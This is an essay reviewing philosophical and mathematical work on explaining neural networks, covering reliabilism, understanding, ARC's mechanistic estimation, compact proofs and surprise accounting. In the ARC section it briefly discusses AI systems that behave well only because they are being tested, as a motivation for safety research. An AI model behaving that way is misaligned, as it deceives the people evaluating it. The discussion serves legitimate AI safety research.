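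Ayonrinde and Jaburi stand between the two camps. They call the trace the "straightforward explanation" and describe it as a formal proof that the network gives a given output for a given input. It is always available but typically not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

 Theirs is the most reasonable position, as long as we remember that a poor explanation can still be good evidence.

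Short explanations can conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied how networks learn the same algebraic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation looked valid on its own. Every proposed mechanism implies something about the values inside the network, so researchers can compare it with the trace, which records those values.

It is an open question whether there is always a better explanation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given good explanations and enough time, and its weak form holds that they could understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no one could translate into terms people understand.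 Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but they say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without it.

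## The philosophical argument over whether testing can replace understanding

If some networks rely on concepts that nobody can translate, people who want to use them can judge them only by testing. Many users are already in that position. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program usually learns how often it was right on past scans but very little about how it works. Several philosophers think such a record can be enough, though not all for the same purpose.

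A good test record might make it reasonable to act on a system's outputs, justify believing a particular output, or help people understand whatever the system makes predictions about. Suppose a screening program flags 90 percent of people who have a certain cancer and 10 percent of people who don't, and that one person in a hundred has it. Among 10,000 people, it flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 without. A doctor who knows these figures should order further tests for a patient it flags, but she shouldn't believe that the patient has cancer, because the chance is only about 8 percent. Even if the program made no mistakes, she wouldn't learn from its outputs why anyone got the disease.

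Alex John London argues mainly for reliance, and Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue for belief. Sullivan goes further in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* and argues that networks nobody can follow sometimes give understanding.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) points out that doctors have often used treatments they didn't understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have treated mood disorders with lithium for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment that should work in theory may do nothing or do harm. London concludes that patients could suffer if hospitals chose a less accurate system because its workings were easier to explain. He would rather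 developers showed that a system is accurate at the particular task doctors will use it for.

Medicine has a good example of the danger he has in mind. After a heart attack, extra heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported that two of these drugs did suppress the extra beats, but that patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

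The comparison with drugs is weaker when results from one place are applied to another. Aspirin acts on human chemistry, which is much the same everywhere, so doctors can learn a lot about their own patients from a trial done elsewhere. A network may have learned to rely on something local, such as the code for a hospital ward. London can reply that each hospital should then run its own test. That seems right, but it means that evidence from testing a network in one hospital is less useful in another than evidence from drug trials is.

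### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the fullest defense of believing a system's results without understanding how it produced them. It starts from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s. On this theory, a belief is justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. For example, most people know nothing about the optics of the eye, but they are justified in believing what they see in good light.

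Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations, which also have too many steps for anyone to check. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers may believe a simulation's results if they have evidence that the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of such evidence. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results agree with measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether different models give the same result. The other two are the history of successes and failures with similar simulations, and the judgment of experts.

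Durán has since extended the view to AI. In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), he and Karin Jongsma argued that a medical system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, but that she needs further, ethical reasons before acting on it. The screening example showed the reverse, that it can be reasonable to act without believing. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Durán adds indicators suited to machine learning, including performance measures and the working practices of a research community.

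Some of the original indicators apply poorly to trained networks. Programmers can verify that a weather simulation solves the equations it is supposed to solve, but a trained network has no such equations to check it against. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence, because two networks trained on the same data may share the same mistake. Judging a network's reliability therefore depends mostly on its track record.

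John Symons and Ramón Alvarado (2019) argue in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* that scientists should not trust a simulation just because nothing seems wrong. People usually trust witnesses and their own eyes on that basis, but science, they argue, has stricter standards than everyday life. In their view, trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. A reliabilist can accept most of this, since the indicators of reliability are largely evidence and good engineering. The main disagreement is about theory, which a trained network usually lacks.

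Another worry, that nobody can test enough, applies more to rare failures than to overall error rates. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no branches has about a billion possible paths, and a network has vastly more, but testers can estimate an error rate without trying them all. The 8,977 mammograms in the breast-density network's test set are enough to estimate its rate of agreement with the experts to within about one percentage point, provided that future scans resemble those. Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a system makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, its users can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in 10,000.

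*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends trust in opaque models by comparing them with human experts. Eye-tracking studies of chess players found that what experts look at often doesn't match the reasoning they report. People still trust experts with good records, so Oh thinks they can trust models with good records too. Oh also argues that approximate explanations of a model can yield scientific understanding if researchers test the explanations and state their limits.

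I find none of these replies sufficient against a difficulty that reliabilists have long called the generality problem.

Any output belongs to many classes, and the system may have a different error rate in each. If the breast-density network matches the experts less often on blurred scans, a radiologist with a blurred scan needs the rate for that narrower class, as Hempel's rule of maximal specificity requires. Testers can measure that rate only if someone suspects that blur matters, which takes some idea of what the network responds to. So a test record gives better grounds for relying on a system in general than for believing one particular output.

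### Whether opacity is what limits understanding

Sullivan begins with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling built to study segregation. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70 percent of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay put when most of its neighbors are of the other kind. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, whether someone runs it on a computer or on a table.

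To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also need evidence that people move for this reason. They found limited evidence of this only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits understanding more than opacity does.

She compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, was trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict which of 78 medical problems a patient would develop. It did well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the number of tests was little help in identifying who was ill. The network's predictions may therefore have reflected doctors' decisions as well as disease. Deep Patient shows that records can be used to predict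 illness, but it doesn't explain why people fall ill.

Another network recognizes melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so Sullivan thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. At the other extreme, a network that classified people as gay or straight from photographs on dating sites gives no understanding of what causes sexual orientation. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was gay 91 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network could have used grooming and the way people pose.

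The comparison shows that evidence about the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are opaque. Testing that would require comparing an opaque model with a transparent one while keeping the evidence fixed. Sullivan also accepts that someone who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would understand very little. She thinks scientists know more than that about networks, because they know how training works and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

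Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), which Boge and Mosig discuss in *Put it to the Test* (2025). Räz and Beisbart accept Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, such as a better overall grasp of a subject, but deny it for understanding why something happens. A network that predicts protein structures may give biologists a better overall grasp of proteins without helping them understand why proteins have those structures. Schelling's readers know the rule that moves the coins, whereas researchers often don't know which features a network uses or how it combines them.

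### An explanation that nobody can use

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, asks when a scientist who forecasts the weather with a network understands why the weather turned out as it did. She needs an explanation that is correct, at least in its main points. She must also accept it for good reasons and be able to draw conclusions from it, for example about what would have happened if the air had been warmer. The network's forecast amounts to this argument:

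```
Premise 1    The weather now has characteristics x.
Premise 2    Later weather depends on present weather
             as the network's function f specifies.
-----------------------------------------------------
Conclusion   The weather tomorrow will have characteristics y.
```

If the network has a good record, the premises give good grounds to expect the conclusion, and anyone can test premise 2 by waiting a day. The argument therefore nearly meets both of Hempel's requirements, but it doesn't seem to explain the weather. Premise 2 is like the gunners' rule about 45 degrees, which could be used to make predictions but didn't explain anything.

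Beisbart allows that a real explanation may be hidden in premise 2. Perhaps one could break f down into several assumptions, including a law of fluid motion. But a scientist who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether this is so. Even if she has reason to think that the network contains the right explanation, she can't state it or reason with it. She is like someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is but doesn't know himself.

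The scientist could explore what-if questions by changing the network's inputs. Beisbart replies that if anything then understands the weather, it is the scientist and the computer together, and that people usually want to know what they understand on their own. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. A forecaster may not care what she understands without the computer, but a scientist who wants to apply the explanation to a different problem will.

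Beisbart concedes that if a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would plausibly have captured real laws or causes. He thinks present networks are too narrow for this argument. That claim is more convincing for a weather network than for a language model, which answers questions on almost any subject.

### How the cure for scurvy failed

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show what can go wrong when people have a tested remedy but no explanation of why it works. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that adding lemons to sailors' diets cured the disease, in a study that many people regard as the first controlled trial in medicine. The British navy introduced a daily lemon ration in 1797, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why.

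The navy had changed the remedy without realizing that the changes mattered. To preserve the juice, people boiled it or stored it in copper tubes, which destroyed much of what made it work. The navy also replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which were less effective. When the weaker juice failed, people began to doubt the remedy itself. They were also puzzled that humans and guinea pigs got scurvy while most other animals did not.

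In 1933 Albert Szent-Györgyi and Norman Haworth identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents scurvy. This explained the failures, and later work showed that the body needs the vitamin to make collagen. Manufacturers could now produce vitamin C cheaply without lemons.

A trial of boiled juice would have exposed the problem, so a defender of testing could rightly say that the navy tested too little. But every barrel of juice differed from Lind's lemons in countless ways, and nobody could test every difference. Once people knew about vitamin C, they could tell which differences mattered. Still, the navy was right to issue lemons in 1797 rather than wait 136 years for an explanation. The case supports London's argument for using a remedy before anyone can explain it, and Boge and Mosig's argument for continuing to look for the explanation.

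### Testing the explanations too

Boge and Mosig think AI can help scientists explain the world, but only if scientists test the explanations it suggests. Interpretability methods often produce output that suggests an explanation, such as a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced a network. Scientists use background knowledge to turn this output into a hypothesis, and they can easily accept a plausible hypothesis too soon. Boge and Mosig compare this with evolutionary biology, where critics complained that someone could always invent a use for any trait.

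A good test separates a hypothesis from its rivals. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given what is already known:

```
            P(H, given E) - P(H, given not-E)
power  =   -----------------------------------
            P(H, given E) + P(H, given not-E)
```

The score runs from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. Suppose a heat map highlights part of a tissue image, and let H be the hypothesis that the network has found a tumor there. The rival hypothesis is that the network merely responds to bright pixels. Let E be the finding that a chemical stain for tumors marks the same area. If H has a probability of 0.9 given E and 0.1 if E is false, its score is 0.8. If those probabilities are reversed for the rival, its score is −0.8, so the stain is a useful test.

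Researchers ran a test of this kind in 2022, and the stain matched the heat maps. This explained what the network was detecting but not why tumors form. In another study, heat maps for a particular type of tumor highlighted regions that doctors already associated with it, so they gave researchers nothing new to test.

Boge and Mosig's best example comes from drug research. Some molecules act on two targets in the body, and researchers wanted to know why. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to recognize such molecules and then measured how much each part of a molecule contributed to the prediction. For one pair of targets, the important part was often a caffeine structure. A literature search turned up an earlier study in which other molecules with this structure also acted on both targets.

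Boge and Mosig conclude that no other reasonable explanation remained. That conclusion seems too strong to rest on one earlier study, which the researchers found only after forming their hypothesis. A better test, which they also suggest, would compare many varied molecules with and without the caffeine structure.

### Prediction without explanation

Sanja Srećković, Andrea Berber and Nenad Filipović argue that machine learning disrupts the usual connection between prediction and explanation. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022) summarize their case in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*. A traditional statistical model includes assumptions about what causes what, so its success can support a causal explanation. Machine learning models usually include no such assumptions, and it is hard to see how they reach their predictions. Scientists used to value explanations partly because explanations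 led to predictions, but they can now get predictions without explanations.

Srećković and her co-authors think explanation remains worthwhile, because people also want it to understand and to satisfy their curiosity. They expect science to divide into research that aims only at prediction and research that still looks for explanations.

Their argument does not refute Hempel's later position, since he no longer claimed that every good prediction is also an explanation. The scurvy case also suggests that the two kinds of research could not stay separate for long, because people who rely on predictions need explanations when the predictions start to fail.

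Finding those explanations may be difficult. Florian Boge's view is that networks are opaque in two ways, because people may not know how a network works or what it has learned. A network could therefore make a real discovery without any scientist knowing what it was.

### What understanding is for

Whether tests can replace understanding depends partly on why people want understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that people look for understanding in others as a sign of robust competence, the ability to do well in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. A patient can't watch a doctor treat a thousand cases, but she can ask why the doctor chose a treatment. A good answer suggests that the doctor will also cope with an unusual case and would make a good teacher.

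On their account, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related, good enough to make predictions. Such a model also allows a shorter description of the facts. If L is the length of a description in bits, a model M compresses data D when

```
L(M) + L(D, given M)  <  L(D)
```

Suppose a record contains 1,000 letters, each A or B, which alternate except in ten places. Listing the letters takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule might take 40 bits, and locating each exception takes about ten, so the total is about 140. Kepler's laws similarly compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. A stenographer could also have shortened those records with shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets. Queloz and Beckmann therefore reject the idea that understanding simply is compression.

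Queloz and Beckmann also explain that human understanding tends to be simple because people have to remember what they understand, show it to others and teach it. A network trained only to predict doesn't need to do any of this, so it may end up with "opaque understanding", their term for understanding that allows good predictions but is too complicated to communicate.

If understanding matters as a sign of competence, it may matter less where people can measure competence directly. A network can easily process 8,977 mammograms, more than a doctor could read in an afternoon. But robust competence includes handling cases that nobody has thought to test, and a test record alone is a poor guide to those. Queloz and Beckmann say that people can't infer understanding from predictive success alone. The usual signs of understanding may also mislead when people look for them in a machine. A student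 who explains a principle well has probably grasped it, but the *Frogger* network gave sensible reasons for moves that another network had made.

### Whether machines can understand

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition of understanding that doesn't require a human mind. Under this definition, a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target that tracks the property without merely memorizing examples. Stable connections must also link the model to the target, such as the steps that turn a photograph into numbers, and the system must be able to use the model to make predictions. Information that researchers can extract from a network doesn't count if the network never uses it.

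Freeborn suggests checking for memorization by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph, and seeing whether the answer stays the same. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and he argues that many networks have some of it.

The standard is low enough that the two-input network that computes a − b arguably meets it, if someone connects it to a pair of scales. The network tracks which object is heavier, and it gives the right answer for new pairs without having memorized any examples. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and doesn't claim it captures the ordinary meaning of "understanding" or the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. He thinks networks usually fall short of the scientific ideal because their understanding is "fractured". They rely on many partial regularities that work locally rather than on a few general principles,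 and their internal variables often don't match the natural ones for the subject.

Hempel's requirements apply to statements, so a machine's understanding would not by itself meet them. A model inside a network becomes an explanans only when a person or the machine puts it into words or equations.

Hempel thought the purpose of explanation was to show an event as an instance of a general pattern. A machine's understanding could still serve that purpose, since his account does not require the ideal scientist to be human. A machine that could take in eleven million weights and find the pattern in them would be closer to that ideal than any person. Fractured understanding would not be enough, because it lacks general patterns.

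Even if a better machine had the right kind of understanding, people who simply trusted it would be in the same position as Beisbart's forecaster. They would have good reason to think an explanation exists, but no explanation they could use. If the machine stated its explanation, they could at least test that explanation against rival ones, even if they couldn't follow all of it.

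## Mathematical results on explanations that no human needs to read

A computer program might be able to use an explanation that no person can follow. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mathematical research on AI safety, has based its work on this possibility and sets out its plan in *Competing with sampling* (2025). ARC expects the structure inside most neural networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully, so it wants explanations in a formal language. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use the explanation and the network's weights to calculate a number, such as how often the network will give a harmful answer.

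ARC calls this a "non-human understanding". The explanation and the algorithm together are supposed to provide what Hempel called expectability, meaning good grounds for expecting the network to behave in a certain way, without anyone having to understand why it behaves that way.

A computation trace explains a single output, but ARC wants to explain an average over many inputs, which mathematicians call an expected value. A typical question is why a network is right 95 percent of the time.

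### Estimating what tests are unlikely to show

Suppose developers have a program that reads an AI system's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. They want to know how often the system will produce one, so that they can train it to do so less often. Running the system on random inputs and counting the flags works poorly when catastrophic outputs are rare. If one input in a billion produces a catastrophic output, a million random tests will find none 99.9 percent of the time.

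ARC's example shows how knowing the structure could help. Suppose the program flags an output only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million, and the system's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a flag is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6, or 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, or 50 minutes at a thousand runs per second. Waiting for all three conditions to occur together takes about 10^18 runs, or about 30 million years at the same speed.

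The estimate depends on the claim that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A few million runs would be enough to reveal an error that large, but a subtler dependence could go unnoticed because nobody can wait for 10^18 runs. The developers therefore need a reason, based on the system itself, to believe that the conditions are independent.

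A small logic circuit shows what an explanation might contribute. The circuit outputs TRUE when (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) is true, and each input is true half the time. An algorithm that estimates how often the circuit outputs TRUE by treating all the parts as independent multiplies four factors of 1/2 and gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit has only three inputs. A useful explanation here is that both halves of the circuit use x2, which lets the algorithm correct its estimate without running the circuit.

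### Deduction instead of sampling

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it is deduced from the network's structure and not from a sample of its outputs. ARC's second example shows how strictly it applies this definition. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, each n bits long, and a simple argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time.

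Someone who relied on sampling would conclude that the average is about 1. ARC's estimator returns 100/2^n, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It includes the 100 checked outputs and leaves its estimate for the others at 0, because nothing in the structure connects them to the checked ones.

For most purposes this would be unreasonable. A hospital, for example, should trust a scanner more after seeing it give the right answer 100 times in a row. But ARC is concerned with systems that may behave well because someone is testing them. Training favors outputs that look good to the people or programs that grade them, so good behavior in tests is weak evidence of how such a system behaves elsewhere. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator may return 1 once it is given that explanation.

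Galileo deduced the rule that the gunners had learned by sampling. ARC makes a similar distinction for neural networks. Sampling shows that there must be some reason for a network's average output, but only a mechanistic estimate requires finding it.

One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2026 that the rule against generalizing from samples also applies to a network's parts. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they do so in general. It can still choose at random what to check. Suppose we want the average score of the whole numbers up to 2^30, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler picks m numbers at random and divides their total score by m. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the scores are balanced and unrelated can check the same m numbers, but it estimates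 that the unchecked scores average 0, so it divides the total by 2^30.

### Proofs of a network's accuracy

A proof is the strictest kind of deduction. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how accurate some very small networks were. They trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all 64^4, or about 17 million, possible lists. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of them.

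The researchers first worked out how the networks found the largest number. The attention on a number grew about 3.4-fold each time the number went up by one, so the largest number received most of it. The network then copied the number that received the most attention.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to design 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation on the network's weights, and they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measured understanding by counting "unexplained dimensions", the quantities that remain free even if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. A proof that checks every list assumes nothing about structure, so all 64 scores for each of the 17 million lists are free, about a billion quantities in total. The table gives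 averages over the 151 networks for four of the proofs.

| Proof | Accuracy is at least | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.9% | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Avoid going through every set of three numbers | 70.2% | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Also approximate the attention calculation | 31.6% | 2^21 | 2^12 |

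The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantees weaken quickly as the proofs get shorter still. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which suggests that a short proof requires some understanding of the network. Proofs of similar length also gave tighter guarantees for networks that more closely matched the researchers' simplified picture.

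The short proofs gave weak guarantees because their simplified picture of the network was slightly wrong in several places, and a proof has to allow for the worst way those small errors could combine. When the researchers simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, the problem will be much worse in networks with a hundred layers than in the one-layer networks they studied.

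ARC helped fund this work and concluded from it, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's reason was that a proof has to rule out every hidden interaction, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC prefers to assume there is no structure until someone points some out, and then revise the estimate. In the same way, people can guess that about a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros without waiting for a proof. When ARC tried this on the network that picks the largest of four numbers, its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

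But a guess of this kind can be wrong even if every step of the calculation is correct. ARC calls such explanations defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn them. The indefeasibility thesis therefore doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover I-S explanations.

### The matching sampling principle

Mechanistic estimates can be wrong, so ARC compares their accuracy with that of sampling. If we average a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, for example, 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate in about the same time.

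More precisely, let M be a type of network and θ its weights. The network takes two inputs, c and x, both strings of random bits. The matching sampling principle states that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

```
1. Run time    G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant times
               (1/ε²) × (time to run the network once).

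2. Error       mean over c of [ G(θ, π, c, ε) - A(c) ]²
                   ≤  ε² × mean over c of V(c),
               where A(c) and V(c) are the mean and variance of
               the network's output over x, with c held fixed.

3. Mechanism   G is mechanistic.
```

The first two conditions are ordinary mathematics, but the third is still informal. ARC says that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though its opinions about particular cases are firm enough to guide its research. Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so everything new in the principle depends on the third. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but the principle can't serve as one until someone defines "mechanistic".

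ARC includes the input c so that an explanation can't simply contain the answer. ARC's first version of the principle had only x, and an explanation could satisfy it by containing just the network's average output, which the estimator would copy. That would be accurate and fast, but it would explain no more than Hempel's argument that the mercury dropped because it dropped and then rose. ARC therefore fixes the explanation first and then chooses c at random. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages to estimate, too many to write down, so an explanation can help with a random one only if it contains something about how the network works. ARC requires accuracy only on average over c, because some values of c might make the network run a program that the explanation could not have covered.

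The principle may be too optimistic, since sampling works whether or not anyone knows why a network behaves as it does. ARC defends it with the example of a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. ARC argues that a difference too large to be chance must have a cause, and that the explanation can describe it. Several parts of the circuit might share inputs, as in the circuit that used x2 twice. Or only ten of the bits might matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. In that case the explanation only needs to specify those ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations itself.

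An explanation of a network may exist but be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer could scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could feasibly find the explanation by studying the finished network. ARC therefore also proposes a version of the principle in which a second algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This would take about as much time as the training itself.

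ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that the explanation is true, because training might pick out a network whose average is unusual by sheer luck, and there may be no short way to verify this. The explanation would then have to include this fact without proof. Hempel would presumably have objected, since he required the statements in an explanation to be true. ARC can answer that a false explanation would lead to bad estimates, which people could detect by sampling. But sampling wouldn't reveal a bad estimate of a very rare event, and rare events are the main reason for wanting these explanations.

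### Counting surprise

An estimate can be accurate even if it leaves much of a network unexplained. ARC measures how complete an explanation is with a method it calls surprise accounting. The method measures how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

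The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the fact still is if the explanation is right. A good explanation makes the total small, so adding details alone does not improve the score.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this takes one bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the surprise to 256 × log2(1/0.75), or about 106 bits. The best explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

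The count depends on what we assume beforehand. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely. With more possible gates, the same observation would count as more than one bit.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies these ideas to trained networks. It is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has worked most on a family of networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

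The simplest model ARC describes has 10 parameters. Its task is to pick the smaller of two numbers, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC wanted to deduce this error rate from the model's weights.

We can treat each pair of numbers as a point on a plane. The right answer changes at the line x0 = x1. The network's answer depends on the sign of a0·x0 − a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the point is in. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular one of the coefficients is larger, and it is. The other two regions contain the line x0 = x1, and the network would always be right there only if the coefficients were equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048 (2^11), so the network's dividing line is slightly tilted. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between its line and the correct one. Together, the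 slivers span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π radians in a circle, or about one part in 13,000.

The surprise of this explanation comes from three sets of checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2^11 in each of 2 regions | 22 |
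| Total | 40 |

The calculation gives almost exactly the measured error rate, so the surprise given the explanation is close to zero and the total is about 40 bits. ARC says that people fully understand a network when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it, roughly the number of yes-or-no choices training had to get right. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches that number, since training probably had to make the two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. This is a reasonable guess, but ARC did not measure the optimization.

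ARC also used the analysis to choose ten weights by hand that never give a wrong answer. With those weights, the network uses the same method as the two-input network that computes a − b. The trained network uses a slightly flawed version of this method, which is simple enough for anyone to understand.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Even at this size, checking every region separately would produce too much surprise, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. ARC's estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the first network.

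The third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so ARC looked for units with recognizable functions. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. Others track the largest number with one particular number left out. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. ARC built a larger network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99 percent of the time.

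Even so, ARC could describe only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden units in this way. It also couldn't work out how much its approximations affected the result, so it couldn't deduce that the network would be right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC's researchers understood part of the network but couldn't derive its accuracy, which is the reverse of the situation with a computation trace. Their account fails Hempel's requirement of expectability, even though they learned more from it than they would have from a trace.

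ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It says it would consider success on most of the larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough. Volunteers have since described more of the 432-parameter network's units, but nobody appears to have met the challenge.

### Wide networks with random weights

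ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, every unit receives numbers from every unit in the previous layer. The paper estimates each network's average output when its inputs are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

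The two-input network illustrates the first step. Suppose a and b are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then a − b is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so unit 1 outputs √2/√(2π), or about 0.564, on average. Unit 2 has the same average by symmetry, so the average of y is 0. We get both averages without running the network. An estimate of unit 1's average from 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.008.

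Later layers are harder because the first layer's outputs no longer follow a bell curve after ReLU, and different units' outputs are related through their shared inputs. Wu and colleagues describe the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances, which measure how much each unit varies, and the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, so they measure how far a layer departs from it.

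The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. It replaces ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well for the values likely to occur. It returns the averages for the last layer.

No computer could track all the cumulants of a wide network. In a full table, a layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones. The algorithm therefore stops at some order K. This adds little error in a wide random network, because the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of units per layer. The algorithm needs special adjustments for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. Without these adjustments, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

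They also proved that their best method is faster than sampling. To reach a squared error of about ε² on a network with a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof requires the activation functions to be polynomials, which ReLU is not, and ε² to be no larger than a constant times 1/n². The result also concerns the average over random weights as the network becomes very wide, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a network of a particular size.

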